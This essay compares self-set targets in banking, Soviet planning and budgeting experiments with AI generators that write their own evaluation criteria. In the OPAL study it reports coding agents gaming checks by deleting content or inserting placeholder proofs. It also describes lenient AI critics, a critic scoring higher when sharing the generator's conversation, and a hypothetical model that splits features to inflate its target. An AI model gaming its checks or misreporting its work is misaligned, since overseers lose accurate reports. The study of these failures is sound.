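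Two companies can meet the IEEE's conditions for independence and still use the same language model. Ghanem therefore proposes measuring independence directly, by comparing how often a checker misses the builder's own errors with how often it misses errors that someone else planted. In the example, the checker misses 100% of the builder's errors and would miss 20% of errors spread evenly over the tasks, a ratio of 5. A ratio of 1 would mean that the builder and checker fail independently. Ghanem also offers an untested hypothesis that AI systems for building, defending and attacking software fail together when they share the same origins.

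Having someone else write the test doesn't remove the problem if the request is unclear. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote programs to the same specification, and the programs often failed on the same inputs. In the new experiment, coding agents wrote the programs, using models from several companies and three programming languages. The researchers ran 48 of these programs on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from parts of the specification that were especially hard or ambiguous.

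Using a variety of programs still helped, as the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 when three programs voted on each answer. But a vote among programs cannot determine what someone meant by an ambiguous request. Ghanem thinks that deciding what the specification should require is one of the few jobs that must stay with people, but that other kinds of software can do much of the independent checking.

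### Banks that estimate their own risk

Banking regulators have let banks write part of their own test. A bank has to fund some of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses. Until 2007, regulators sorted loans into broad groups and fixed a capital requirement for each. The international rules called Basel II then let banks use their own models to estimate the probability that a borrower would default within a year. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needed for the loan. Supervisors had to approve each model, and a bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years.

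Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, compared these estimates with what happened to German loans from 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 adopted the new system and moved their loans to it in stages. For several years, these banks therefore had some loans whose capital requirements depended on their estimates and others whose requirements did not.

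| | Estimate sets the requirement | Estimate makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, range over the years | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The loans with the lower estimates defaulted more often. To rule out differences between borrowers, Behn and colleagues also looked at firms that borrowed from several banks at once. For the same firm in the same year, estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they determined the bank's capital requirement.

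The understatement was greatest where it saved the most capital. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks put the average probability of default at 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. For an unsecured loan of €100 in this group, the estimates implied €1.90 of capital, while the actual default rate would have required €6.10. Across all loans under the new system, Behn and colleagues put the shortfall at roughly €34.7 billion, or 76% of the capital then required for the unsecured lending. Banks with less capital to spare also gave lower default estimates for the same firm.

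The higher interest rates suggest that banks knew these loans were riskier, but Behn and colleagues do not allege fraud. The bias was mainly in new loans, and banks did not cut their estimates for existing loans when those loans moved to the new system. Some of the bias may have been unintentional, because when several banks compete for a borrower, one whose model is too optimistic is more likely to make the loan.

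This case supports the strict view because the banks' knowledge did not protect against bias. The models that set capital requirements were better than the others at predicting which firms would default, yet they understated the overall level of risk. Approval by supervisors did not prevent this either, because they had hundreds of models to check, could not see the interest rates, and needed years of defaults to show that a model was wrong.

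But the researchers doubt that models written by supervisors would have solved the problem, since banks would have adapted their lending to those models too. Regulators let banks keep using their own models instead of returning to strict separation. The EU's 2024 revision of its bank capital rules states that internal models tend to underestimate risk, and introduces a floor based on the standard method. *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks* reports that a bank's own models cannot bring its capital requirement below 72.5% of the standard figure. The floor limits the effect of a self-written standard, as EvoRubric's permanent base rubric does.

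### What separation costs

The old banking rules show what can go wrong when outsiders who know too little write the criteria. The rules required the same capital for a safe loan and a risky loan in the same group, so banks could earn more by choosing the risky one. Outsiders would have needed to know a great deal to correct this, since many banks had more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters.

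An outsider who writes software tests can have the same difficulty. Suppose the project in the sorting example stores each score as text, such as "85 points". The builder knows this from reading the rest of the code. Someone working from the request alone would test the function with plain numbers and might reject a correct program.

Outside authors are also expensive, as Sharma and colleagues found with their expert-written rubrics. A separate model costs much less but still adds expense. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a verifier that started afresh caught more planted faults than the builder's own tests. However, some of its tests were invalid, and this checking used 67,000 to 126,000 extra tokens (pieces of text that a model reads or writes) per piece of software. A separate model also doesn't remove the need for people, since *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness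 for LLM Code* (2026) found that writing a correct specification still takes a human.

An outside author could make up for missing knowledge by asking the generator what the task involves and where the work is likely to go wrong. The answers would improve the criteria, but they would also let the generator influence its own test.

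## The view that incentives and review can keep self-written criteria honest

Supporters of a middle view accept that a generator that shares its knowledge will influence its own test, and they try to make that influence safe. They would let the generator propose the criteria, but design the rewards so that an honest proposal earns the highest reward, and have someone else agree to the proposal before the work begins.

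Incentives can get the generator to reveal what it knows about its own abilities, which a reviewer may be unable to see, while review can catch a missing or badly chosen criterion, which a payment formula cannot. Economists have developed a detailed theory of such incentives and tested it on people. The evidence on review below comes mainly from AI coding systems that did not reward the generator for an honest proposal, so it does not show how well the two safeguards work together.

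### A bonus for naming an honest target

Soviet planners gave each enterprise a production target and a bonus fund that depended on meeting it. Managers knew more than the planners about what their factories could produce, and a low target was easier to meet, so they had a reason to understate their capacity. In 1971 the government began introducing a bonus rule meant to remove that reason. Weitzman (1976) set out the logic of the rule mathematically in *The New Soviet Incentive Model*.

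The planners first announce a tentative target and a base bonus. The enterprise can then name a higher or lower target of its own. The bonus rises by β for each unit by which the named target exceeds the planners' figure, and falls by β for each unit below it. At the end of the period, the enterprise gains α for each unit it has produced above its own target, or loses γ for each unit it has fallen short. If p is the planners' figure, t the named target and y the actual output, then

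bonus = base + β(t − p) + α(y − t) when y is at least t

bonus = base + β(t − p) − γ(t − y) when y is below t

The rule works only if 0 < α < β < γ. Soviet instructions set α at least 30% below β and γ at least 30% above β.

Suppose that α = 1, β = 2 and γ = 4, that the planners' figure is 80, and that the manager knows the factory will produce 100. Naming a target of 100 adds 2 × 20 = 40 to the base. Naming 90 adds 20 for the target and 10 for the ten extra units, for a total of 30. Naming 110 adds 60 for the target but loses 40 for the shortfall, for a net 20. Each unit of understatement costs the enterprise β − α = 1, and each unit of overstatement costs it γ − β = 2. The honest figure pays best whatever the planners' figure is, so the planners do not need to guess well.

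Managers are rarely so certain. Consider a manager who is thinking of raising the target by one unit. If output turns out to be above the target, the change gains β − α. If output turns out to be below it, the change loses γ − β. The best target is the one at which the expected gain and loss are equal:

(β − α) × P(y ≥ t) = (γ − β) × P(y < t)

Since the two probabilities add up to 1, this gives

P(y < t) = (β − α) / (γ − α)

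With the numbers above, the result is (2 − 1)/(4 − 1), or one third, so the manager should name a target that the factory has a one-in-three chance of missing. If output is equally likely to fall anywhere between 70 and 130, that target is 90.

| Target named | Added to the base if output is certain to be 100 | Average added if output could be anywhere from 70 to 130 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 17.5 |
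| 90 | 30 | 20 |
| 100 | 40 | 17.5 |
| 110 | 20 | 10 |

An honest target under this rule is therefore a particular point in the manager's forecast, not necessarily the average. The planners choose that point when they set the coefficients, so they know how to interpret the target. Weitzman recommends making β proportional to the value of a unit promised in advance, α to the value of a unit that arrives unexpectedly, and γ to the loss from an unexpected shortfall. γ should be high for enterprises that supply raw materials, because a shortage can hold up many other factories. Those enterprises will then name cautious targets.

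A manager who dislikes risk will name a lower target than the formula gives. The chance to work harder raises the target. Suppose that making up one missing unit takes effort that the manager considers as bad as losing 3 in bonus, which is less than the penalty of 4. The manager will then make up any shortfall, and 3 replaces γ in the formula. The best target rises to the midpoint of the forecast, 100, and the factory always reaches it.

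An obvious objection is that paying for output without any target would also remove the reason to understate. Weitzman answers that planners need to know in advance roughly what each enterprise will produce, because other enterprises depend on it. Likewise, if someone can measure an AI system's results from outside, a developer can reward those results directly. A target set by the generator is useful only if somebody needs to know beforehand what it will deliver, for instance to decide whether to give it the task.

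Weitzman thought the reform looked like "a clever innovation" but withheld final judgement until its results were known. Some enterprises reportedly had trouble understanding the rule, and planners were sometimes unsure how strictly to apply it. The rule also left room for the ratchet effect, in which good results now lead to higher targets later. In university lecture slides, Grigoriadis gives this as the reason the scheme did not work in practice.

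### Testing the idea on people

Accounting researchers have tested similar pay rules in lab experiments. They measure budgetary slack, the gap between what people expect to achieve and the lower target they propose. They call a pay rule truth-inducing if people earn the most by reporting what they actually expect to achieve. *Determinants of Moral Judgments Regarding Budgetary Slack* (Hobson, Mellon and Stevens, 2011) compared a truth-inducing rule with a more ordinary one.

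The 104 participants, mostly business students, used a key to turn two-digit numbers into letters. Six correct letters made one unit of production. They worked for five three-minute periods. Before each period, they set a budget, which was the number of units the company would judge them against. The instructions said that the company wanted budgets to match the participants' own forecasts, but left them free to choose.

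Half of the students received $1.35 per period plus $0.05 for each unit above their budget. The others received $0.10 for each unit in their budget, plus $0.05 for each unit above it or minus $0.15 for each unit below it. The second rule has the same form as the Soviet one, with the planners' figure set to zero. Under it, a student earns the most on average by setting the budget at the median of their forecast. Stevens (2002), in *The Effects of Reputation and Ethics on Budgetary Slack*, had already reported on the students paid under the first, ordinary rule, who produced about 15 units each in the last period. The following table shows what a student who produces 15 units would earn.

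| Budget | Ordinary rule | Truth-inducing rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.10 | $0.75 |
| 10 | $1.60 | $1.25 |
| 15 | $1.35 | $1.50 |
| 20 | $1.35 | $1.25 |

In the last period, slack averaged 41.1% of expected production under the ordinary rule and 3.6% under the truth-inducing one. The setting favoured such a large effect, because the students found their output easy to forecast and had seen worked examples of what different budgets would pay.

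The truth-inducing rule may also have made students less likely to see slack as unethical. Afterwards, the researchers asked them whether setting a budget far below their forecast would have been unethical. Of those with the ordinary rule, 65% agreed, compared with 35% of those with the truth-inducing rule, even though the first group had created far more slack. Hobson and colleagues suggest that the ordinary rule made people notice a conflict between honesty and money, which the truth-inducing rule did not create. If so, people who are used to being paid for honesty might be less careful when the payment is missing, but the experiment did not test this.

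Truth-inducing pay is most useful when the superior doesn't know what the subordinate can do. Chow, Cooper and Waller (1988) varied both the pay rule and whether the superior had this information, and found that the truth-inducing rule reduced slack significantly only when the superior lacked it. In a separate 1988 experiment by Waller, summarised by Stevens, switching to truth-inducing pay significantly reduced slack only among risk-neutral people. This fits Weitzman's result that risk-averse people name lower targets.

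Simpler measures can also reduce slack. According to Stevens, a 1991 study by Chow and colleagues found that a lower limit on budgets, based on past performance, worked as well as truth-inducing pay. *The Effect of Fairness in Contracting on the Creation of Budgetary Slack* (Libby, 2003) reports an experiment in which people with an ordinary pay rule created less slack when their contracts were set through a fair process. With truth-inducing pay, slack was low whether or not the process was fair, so an advantage of this incentive is that it does not rely on goodwill.

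Groups set easier targets than individuals did in *Budgetary Slack Creation and Task Performance* (Kohlmeyer and Hunton, 2004). In the study, 295 students set budgets, 79 of them alone and the rest in 72 groups of three. Truth-inducing pay reduced slack for both individuals and groups. But the groups created more slack than the individuals under both pay rules, although Kohlmeyer and Hunton had expected this only under the ordinary one. Deciding together seems to have made the groups more cautious. For the middle view, this suggests that agreement between several parties is a poor safeguard if they all stand to gain from a low target.

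Companies rarely use truth-inducing schemes, as Hobson and colleagues point out, so this evidence comes mainly from students doing short tasks. It is good evidence that a pay rule can make people honest about how much they will produce when somebody else counts the output.

### An honest target for the wrong thing

The students had no say in what counted as a unit. In a footnote, Weitzman likewise assumes that the enterprise cannot change its inputs or its mix of products. Without that assumption, a factory judged on the value of its output could switch to goods that were easy to make and had a high official price. It would then set an honest target for goods that fewer people needed.

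A generator that writes its own criteria chooses what to measure as well as how much to promise. Suppose the model that can build seven of the ten features a task requires is rewarded under the Soviet formula, with the same coefficients and a planners' figure of five features. If someone else writes the list of features, the model does best by naming seven, which adds 4 to its reward. Naming six would add 3, and naming eight would add 2. But if the model writes the list, it can split each feature into two, then name and deliver 14. This adds 18 and makes the forecast accurate by the model's own count, but the user still gets the same seven features.

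The scheme leads an author to set the level of a target honestly only if someone else measures the output, and it does not stop the author from choosing an easy or irrelevant measure. It would suit a task such as repairing as many faults as possible from a list of 200 that the generator cannot change, but it could not determine what a report on a rare disease should cover.

A fixed measure can also go wrong if nobody specifies what the generator must leave intact. *OPAL* (2026) describes coding agents that improve libraries of computer-checked proofs, for example by making them smaller. In one experiment, the agents attempted 30 tasks with different versions of a contract protecting the library's content. Without the contract, 27 results passed on the main measure alone, but 13 broke the contract's rules, mostly by deleting content or replacing proofs with a placeholder. When the researchers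 showed the agents the rules without enforcing them, only 2 of 27 accepted results broke them. With enforcement, the agents made 26 genuine improvements, compared with 14 without the contract.

Telling the agents what to preserve therefore prevented most of the false gains. This supports setting clear criteria before work starts, but the agents had not written these rules. An agent that wrote its own contract could have left out the rule against deletion, and its results would have passed. A bonus for accurate forecasts would not correct that omission, so the middle view also requires someone to review what the criteria cover.

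### Agreeing on the criteria before the work starts

In March 2026, Anthropic described one way to organise such a review, used in the experimental coding system mentioned earlier. Its engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran built the system, which gave Claude models three roles. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full description of a program. A generator then built the program one feature at a time, in stages called sprints, and a critic tested the results.

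Before each sprint, the generator and critic exchanged files until they agreed on a "sprint contract", which set out what the generator would build and how to verify it. Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk on Anthropic's work with this system, say the critic's job during the negotiation was to challenge weak tests, missing edge cases and excessive scope. After the sprint, the critic clicked through the running program as a user would and checked whether it met the contract.

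In one run, a one-sentence request for a tool to make retro video games became a plan for 16 features in ten sprints. The contract for the third sprint, which covered the level editor, had 27 criteria. This detail made the critic's complaints more useful. Prabaker and Wilson found that broad criteria tended to produce broad complaints, whereas failing a specific criterion showed the generator what to repair.

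The contracts also let the system postpone detailed decisions. Rajasekaran had kept the planner away from technical details because a mistake there would carry over into everything built later. In an earlier Anthropic system, which could list hundreds of features at the start, later sessions had to carry out any mistaken design decisions on the list. Because the generator proposes detailed criteria just before each stage, it can use what it has learned about the program so far.

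### Who kept the standard high

Besides the criteria negotiated with the generator, Rajasekaran gave the critic general criteria for product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, each with a minimum score. A sprint failed if it fell below any minimum, even if its other scores were high. This prevents high scores on easy criteria from making up for a failure on an important one, as they can in a weighted rubric.

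In a related experiment on web design, an outside author, Rajasekaran, wrote the four criteria and gave the most weight to design quality and originality, because Claude already did well on technical execution and basic usability. A generator optimized for a high score and writing its own criteria would have a reason to choose the opposite weights. Even the first designs, before any feedback from the critic, were noticeably better than designs made without the criteria. But describing the best designs as "museum quality" in the criteria had the side effect of pushing the results towards a similar look.

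When Rajasekaran removed the planner, the generator started building straight from the user's short request and produced a program with fewer features, which Anthropic calls under-scoping. This resembles lowballing, but it is weak evidence that the generator was trying to make the task easier, because the generator had skipped writing a specification and the planner had explicit instructions to be ambitious. The planner was also a Claude model, so its more demanding plans show that a separate role with different instructions can raise the standard even when the underlying model is the same.

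Review alone might not have kept the criteria honest. A critic that objects to excessive scope can make a contract easier to satisfy, and a critic that has only the generator's proposal may not notice what is missing from it. In Anthropic's system, both sides could refer to the planner's description, so the critic could compare the proposal with something the generator had not written.

### The critic also needed supervision

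Early versions of the critic judged work poorly. Rajasekaran saw that they found real faults, then concluded that the faults were unimportant and approved the work. They also tended to test only the obvious uses of a program. Agreeing on good criteria in advance helped little if the critic then excused work that didn't meet them.

Rajasekaran improved the critic over several rounds by reading its logs, looking for judgements that differed from his own, and changing its instructions. He found it much easier to make a separate critic sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work, but the final critic still missed some faults in less prominent features. The review worked as well as it did partly because he had taught the critic what to reject. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* likewise concludes that people remain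 important for calibrating the system at the start and checking quality.

The finished system made a game tool in which Rajasekaran could move a character and play. A single agent had made one that looked plausible, but its characters did not respond to the controls. The finished system cost more than 20 times as much. Prabaker and Wilson said its run took about six hours and cost about $200, and described it as an expensive experiment.

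Anthropic later removed the sprints and the negotiation before each one, but kept the planner. Claude Opus 4.6 could work coherently for over two hours without sprints, so the critic tested the program only after the generator had finished a full build. In a run that produced a music program for $124, the critic reported that users could not drag clips along the timeline, although the planner's description called for that feature. After another round of work, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything.

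The change suggests that negotiated contracts partly compensated for a weaker model. A plan written at the start and a test at the end still caught important omissions. However, the critic could only test what it could perceive. Claude could not hear the music, which listeners thought was poor.

### What the coding systems leave open

Anthropic's account cannot show whether self-written criteria are as good as outside ones, because Rajasekaran never compared the two on the same task. The single agent lacked the full system's planner, separate critic and contracts, and it used far less computing. Any of these differences could explain why the full system made a better game, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the contracts. The account describes only a few runs, judged largely by the person who designed the system, and gives no figures for how often the critic rejected a proposal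 or made it stricter. It is still useful evidence that the method is workable and that critics need tuning.

*Software Delegation Contracts* (2026) isolated the effect of an explicit contract on small programming tasks. All 64 runs passed hidden tests, with or without a contract, so the contract could not make the work more correct, but it made the work easier to review. Reviewers favoured the contract version in 62 of 90 paired scores and never favoured the other version. In their notes, they credited things the contract had required, such as test counts from before and after the change, reasons for each altered file, and a statement of limitations. Such evidence helps a reviewer check a claim that the work is done. The tasks were too easy to show whether a contract also helps when the generator is likely to fail.

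A reviewer can become less strict when it shares a conversation with the model it is reviewing. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Paradigm Agent Interaction in Practice*, describe their system buddyMe, in which one model writes a list of deliverables and success criteria and another reviews it before the work begins. They used models from different developers, DeepSeek-v4-pro for the work and GLM-5.1 for the evaluation. They also kept the two conversations separate, because in early development a critic that shared the generator's conversation had given scores 0.12 higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

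The reviewer in buddyMe scores each plan and either approves or rejects it. The score and the decision often conflicted, as when the reviewer gave a plan 0.8 but rejected it. Wang and colleagues found the scores more reliable, so the system accepts any plan that scores at least 0.8, which settles these conflicts in the generator's favour. If a plan still scores below 0.8 after three rounds, the system adopts the generator's latest version anyway. In a test with five tasks, four plans passed in the first round and the fifth needed revision.

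The rule that lets a plan go ahead without reaching the required score defeats much of the purpose of the review, although five tasks are too few to show how often this would happen. A superior who can reject a budget can hold out for a better one, but buddyMe uses the generator's own criteria if the disagreement lasts long enough. A system could instead stop and ask a person, or fall back on criteria that the generator did not write.

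## What people do when they take part in setting their own targets

Companies often let employees help set the targets they will later be judged by. Like self-written criteria, this practice, called participative goal-setting, relies on the person who knows the most about the work, but that person also gains from an easy target. Schatzberg and Stevens (2008), in *Public and Private Forms of Opportunism within the Organization*, cite a 1973 study by Onsi in which 80% of middle managers said they bargained for budgetary slack. Top managers had at least a rough idea of how much slack there was.

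Experiments can measure slack more precisely than surveys because the researcher knows what each person could have achieved. The researcher can also change one condition at a time, such as whether a superior can reject a proposed target.

### How the experiments work

In a standard budgeting experiment, people who alone know what they can do propose a target, and they earn more if it is easy. In one version, they set a target for their own output, as the students who turned numbers into letters did. In the other, they report what a project will cost. Suppose a project brings in 4,000 and will cost 2,600, but only the employee knows the cost. If the employee reports 3,300, the owner pays out that amount and keeps 700. The employee spends 2,600 on the project and keeps the other 700.

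Researchers usually express slack as a share:

slack in an output target = (expected output − target) / expected output

slack in a cost report = (reported cost − actual cost) / (highest cost allowed − actual cost)

Either way, an honest proposal has 0% slack and the most profitable lie has 100%. The employee in the example claimed 700 but could have claimed up to 1,400, so the slack is 50%. A student who expects to produce 15 units and sets a target of 9 has 40% slack.

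If nobody can refuse the proposal, a person who cares only about money will set a target of zero, which is 100% slack. People in the early experiments chose far less. According to Stevens, people paid under an ordinary rule in Waller's 1988 experiment set their budgets at 80% of what they expected to produce, which is 20% slack.

### Reputation and conscience

Stevens reports that Young (1985) found risk aversion to be an important cause of slack, which makes sense because a low target can still be met on a bad day. Young also varied whether the superior knew what the subordinate could produce. This made no significant difference to slack by itself, but subordinates whose superiors had this knowledge felt more pressure to be truthful, and those who felt more pressure created less slack.

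That left open whether people hold back because someone might think badly of them or because they believe slack is wrong. Stevens tried to separate the two in the letter-decoding experiment, using the 52 students on the ordinary pay rule. The experimenter played the manager. Some students reported their last output and their new budget to the manager, others reported only the budget, and the rest reported nothing. To make the privacy believable, students drew numbered poker chips to use instead of names, worked on computers that sent no data to the manager, and collected their pay in numbered envelopes.

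Afterwards the students rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One was that it had mattered to them that the manager thought their budgets appropriate, and the other was that setting a budget far below the forecast would have been unethical.

| What the manager saw | Slack in the last period | Concern for reputation | Ethical concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget and past output | 36% | 4.5 | 4.9 |
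| Budget only | 26% | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Nothing | 60% | 2.8 | 4.6 |

Students' concern for reputation fell as the manager saw less, while their ethical concern hardly changed. Each extra point of concern for reputation was associated with about 5 percentage points less slack, and each extra point of ethical concern with about 7. Among students whose manager saw nothing, concern for reputation no longer predicted slack, but ethical concern still did, as did the sense of responsibility they had shown on a personality test the day before.

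The only statistically significant difference was between the students who reported their budget and those who reported nothing. Having to show someone the target therefore seems to matter, even if that person can't tell how easy it is. The gap between 26% and 36% was well within what chance could produce, so the table doesn't establish that a manager who sees only the budget gets the best results.

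At the average level of slack, restraint cost a student who produced 15 units about 44 cents per period, or a fifth of the most that the rule could have paid. The ratings are weaker evidence about why students held back. Students gave their ratings after setting their budgets, and someone who has just claimed a lot of slack has a reason to say that slack is acceptable. The personality score doesn't have this problem, but it predicted slack clearly only in the group that reported nothing.

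Students also varied widely around the averages. In every group and every period, some claimed the maximum slack and others the minimum. In the group that reported nothing, more students chose the maximum over time, and Stevens notes that slack had not settled by the fifth and last period.

### What happens with more practice

Schatzberg and Stevens gave participants far more practice. Their 96 MBA students worked in pairs for at least 40 rounds, taking turns as a producer, who set the budget, and a manager, who paid for the work. Half the managers had to accept whatever budget the producer proposed.

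In that half, slack averaged 82% the first time people played the producer and 91% the second time. By then, 90% of producers had average slack above 80%. Most people still took slightly less than they could.

Several things may explain why these students held back so much less than the earlier ones. They had longer to learn what paid best. They had also played the other role and seen people propose very low budgets, which Schatzberg and Stevens think they came to regard as normal. Hobson and colleagues point to differences in the set-up: unlike Stevens's instructions, those in the later experiment did not ask for honest budgets, the partners were anonymous, and both could see how the budget divided the money between them. All of this may have made the budget look like a move in a bargaining game instead of a statement that could be true or false.

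The same producers were more restrained when they chose between low and high effort in each round, a choice nobody could see. High effort cost them an extra 15 cents, while the extra output raised their bonus by at most 10 cents on average, so they could expect to lose money by choosing it. They still chose it about a third of the time, and this did not change with practice. Bad behaviour may spread more easily when it is visible, because people can copy only what they see. The experiment wasn't a clean test of that idea, since claiming slack and saving effort also paid different amounts.

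### The power to refuse

The other managers in this experiment could refuse a budget, in which case each partner received $0.50 for the round. This power cut slack by more than half, to between 38% and 40%. No producer in this group combined very high slack with nearly constant low effort, compared with 48% of experienced producers whose managers could not refuse.

Managers did not use the power to drive slack as low as possible, and the payoffs explain why. The producer made either 4 or 10 units in each round. The chance of making 10 was one in three with low effort, which cost the producer $0.05, and two in three with high effort, which cost $0.20. The producer received $0.60 plus $0.05 for each unit above the budget. The manager received $0.20 for each unit produced, minus the producer's pay. The average payoffs for some of the possible combinations were as follows.

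| Budget | Effort | Slack | Producer earns | Manager earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low | 100% | $0.85 | $0.30 |
| 4 | Low | 33% | $0.65 | $0.50 |
| 2 | Low | 67% | $0.75 | $0.40 |
| 2 | High | 75% | $0.70 | $0.70 |

A manager who expects low effort should refuse any budget below 4, since refusing pays $0.50. A purely selfish pair would therefore end up with a budget of 4 and low effort. Both would be better off with a budget of 2 and high effort, even with 75% slack. But the manager then risks the producer taking the easy budget and making little effort, which leaves the manager with only $0.40.

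Many managers took some of that risk. Those who allowed more slack also predicted high effort more often, and they earned money for correct predictions. Slack was higher when the same partners stayed together, which let managers build a reputation for generosity, than when partners changed every round (43% against 35%). The share of rounds with high effort was also higher (42% against 30%). Schatzberg and Stevens conclude that an organisation may not benefit from removing all visible slack if effort is hard to observe. They mention a 1989 field study by Merchant in which companies allowed slack as a reward for good performance.

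This conclusion leaves out the losses from refused budgets. Managers refused about a third of all budgets, and each refusal left the pair with $1.00 to share, when even low effort would have produced $1.15. Schatzberg and Stevens calculated average earnings from the budgets and effort that producers chose, without subtracting these losses. If producers put the same mix of effort into refused and accepted budgets, pairs earned about $1.16 a round when managers could refuse budgets and $1.23 when they could not. Managers themselves still earned more with the power to refuse, about $0.56 compared with a little over $0.40.

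### Does approval make people less honest?

Binghamton University's *Earnest money*, a summary of research by Steven Schwartz and colleagues, reports that people were most honest when subordinates had the final say over the budget. This seems to conflict with the finding that slack halves when a superior can refuse the budget.

Schatzberg and Stevens measured the total slack people created. Rankin, Schwartz and Young (2008), in *The effect of honesty and superior authority on budget proposals*, instead measured how much honesty affects what people claim, by comparing two ways of asking for the same money. Suppose a project brings in 200 and really costs 100. A subordinate who wants to keep 40 can either report a cost of 140 or offer the superior 60 of the profit. Both give the subordinate 40, but only the cost report is a lie. If people claim less when they have to state a cost, the difference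 must come from their reluctance to lie.

Rankin and colleagues found such a gap when the subordinate had the final say, but not when the superior did. They suggest that people whose budget might be refused treat it as a negotiation between self-interested parties rather than a moral question. Requiring approval can therefore make people less honest and still reduce slack, if the fear of refusal reduces it more than the lost honesty would have. Binghamton University likewise says that a firm gains more control when a superior sets the budget, though employees may resent it.

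Douthit and Stevens (2015), in *The Robustness of Honesty Effects on Budget Proposals*, doubted that approval removes the effect of honesty. They suspected that concerns about fairness were obscuring it. An honest cost report gives the superior all the profit, so a subordinate who would like an even split has to lie to get one. That motive should be stronger when subordinates know exactly what the superior earns, which they usually don't in companies.

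Douthit and Stevens let every superior refuse proposals, and varied the wording and what subordinates knew. Each group had 15 subordinates, who made proposals to a different superior in each of 20 rounds. The average slack was as follows.

| What the subordinate had to do | Superior's pay known | Superior's pay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Offer a share of the profit | 56% | 61% |
| State the project's cost | 49% | 41% |

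Requiring subordinates to state a cost as a fact, rather than make an offer, reduced slack by 20 percentage points when the superior's pay was hidden. The reduction was 7 points, and only marginally significant, when the pay was known. Superiors earned 49 per round from the project when subordinates had to state a cost and the superior's pay was hidden, compared with 30 when subordinates made an offer. The change in wording gave superiors no new powers or information. After controlling for the size of the request, superiors were also more likely to refuse a stated cost than an offer, which suggests that they were willing to lose money to punish a lie.

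In a second experiment, Douthit and Stevens also let superiors set the subordinate's salary. Subordinates with higher salaries returned the goodwill by creating less slack, but the saving did not cover the extra pay. Having to state a fact still reduced slack substantially, and this honesty required no extra pay.

These studies do little to weaken the case for approval, but they change how it should work. A reviewer should ask people what they expect to achieve, because the answer can later be shown to be false, rather than what target they would accept, which invites them to bargain.

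### When refusing costs more than the slack

The superiors in these experiments knew little about the projects they were judging, and refusing a project cancelled it. Abdel-Rahim, Kuang and Lill (2026) show how expensive this can be in *The Behavioral Effects of Approval Authority on Budget Reporting*. They added a middle manager to the cost-report experiment. The employee's project brought in 4,000 and cost between 2,000 and 4,000. The employee knew the exact cost, the manager knew only whether it was in the lower or upper half of that range, and the owner knew only the range. In some groups, the manager could set a limit without seeing the report, and any report above it led to a refusal. In the others, the owner funded every project.

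The researchers ran this once in a laboratory, with 147 students, and again online, with 168.

| | Laboratory, no approval | Laboratory, approval | Online, no approval | Online, approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' slack | 49% | 35% | 51% | 28% |
| Owner's income from the employee's project | 520 | 370 | 506 | 400 |

Employees were more honest when owners had to approve their projects, but the owners earned less. An owner received nothing from a refused project, and these losses exceeded what owners saved because employees told smaller lies.

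The managers' limits would also have led them to turn down honest employees. For projects in the lower half of the range, which cost up to 2,950, managers in the laboratory set an average limit of about 2,720. With costs spread evenly, a manager using that limit would turn down a completely honest employee a quarter of the time. For the upper half, the average limit was about 3,540, and a manager using it would turn down an honest employee almost half the time. A stricter reviewer who knew no more would have refused even more good projects.

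How good could a limit be? Suppose employees cared only about money and the owner announced in advance the highest cost, h, that it would fund. Every employee with a real cost below h would then report exactly h, and the owner would keep 4,000 − h. Employees with higher costs would get no funding. With costs spread evenly between 2,000 and 4,000,

owner's average income = (4,000 − h) × (h − 2,000) / 2,000

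With selfish employees, the owner earns the most, 500, when the limit h is 3,000, but has to give up half of all projects. Without any limit, selfish employees would leave the owner with nothing. Yet the owners who funded everything earned 520 and 506, slightly more than the best limit would earn from selfish employees. The employees' partial honesty was worth as much to the owners as an ideal limit, so a poorly designed limit could raise earnings only a little but could lower them a lot.

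The experiments did not let people revise a refused proposal, so they probably exaggerate the drawbacks of requiring approval. In most workplaces, a superior who dislikes a budget sends it back for changes and doesn't abandon the project. Anthropic's coding agents also exchanged proposals until they agreed. When people can revise a refused proposal, honest proposals survive and the main drawback is delay.

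Abdel-Rahim and colleagues also examined how approval power affects the reviewers themselves. Each manager had a separate project and reported its cost to the owner, who always paid. Online, managers with approval power were more honest about their own costs than those without it, leaving 51% of the possible slack unclaimed compared with 38%, but the difference was only marginally significant. The extra income from managers' projects made up for the owner's losses on employees' projects. In the laboratory, managers with approval power were less honest (37% compared with 47%), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

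The researchers propose that judging other people's requests makes managers think about how the owner feels, and that distance strengthens this effect by making people think more about general principles. The evidence is thin. The online managers with approval power said they had considered the owner's feelings more, but this accounted for only part of the difference. The two experiments also took place nine months apart in 2020, one before the pandemic and one during it, and the researchers did not randomly assign students to them. It would be unwise to count on reviewing to make reviewers more honest.

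### What taking part adds to the work

The main benefit people claim for letting employees help set their own targets is that they work harder for goals they helped to choose. Psychologists reported conflicting results on this in the 1980s. Miriam Erez found that people who took part in setting a goal were more committed to it and performed better than people who were given one. Gary Latham found that taking part made little difference if the goals were equally hard.

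Latham and Erez settled their disagreement by designing a series of experiments together, with their colleague Edwin Locke as mediator, and published the results in 1988. The main cause of the disagreement was how each of them had assigned goals. Erez had told people their goal in a few words, while Latham had also given them a reason for it. An assigned goal that came with a reason worked about as well as one that people had helped to set.

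This weakens the case for self-set targets. If people mainly need to understand why a target makes sense, someone else can write it and explain it, and the company gets the motivation without the slack. The case for participation then depends on what the employee already knows or learns by taking part.

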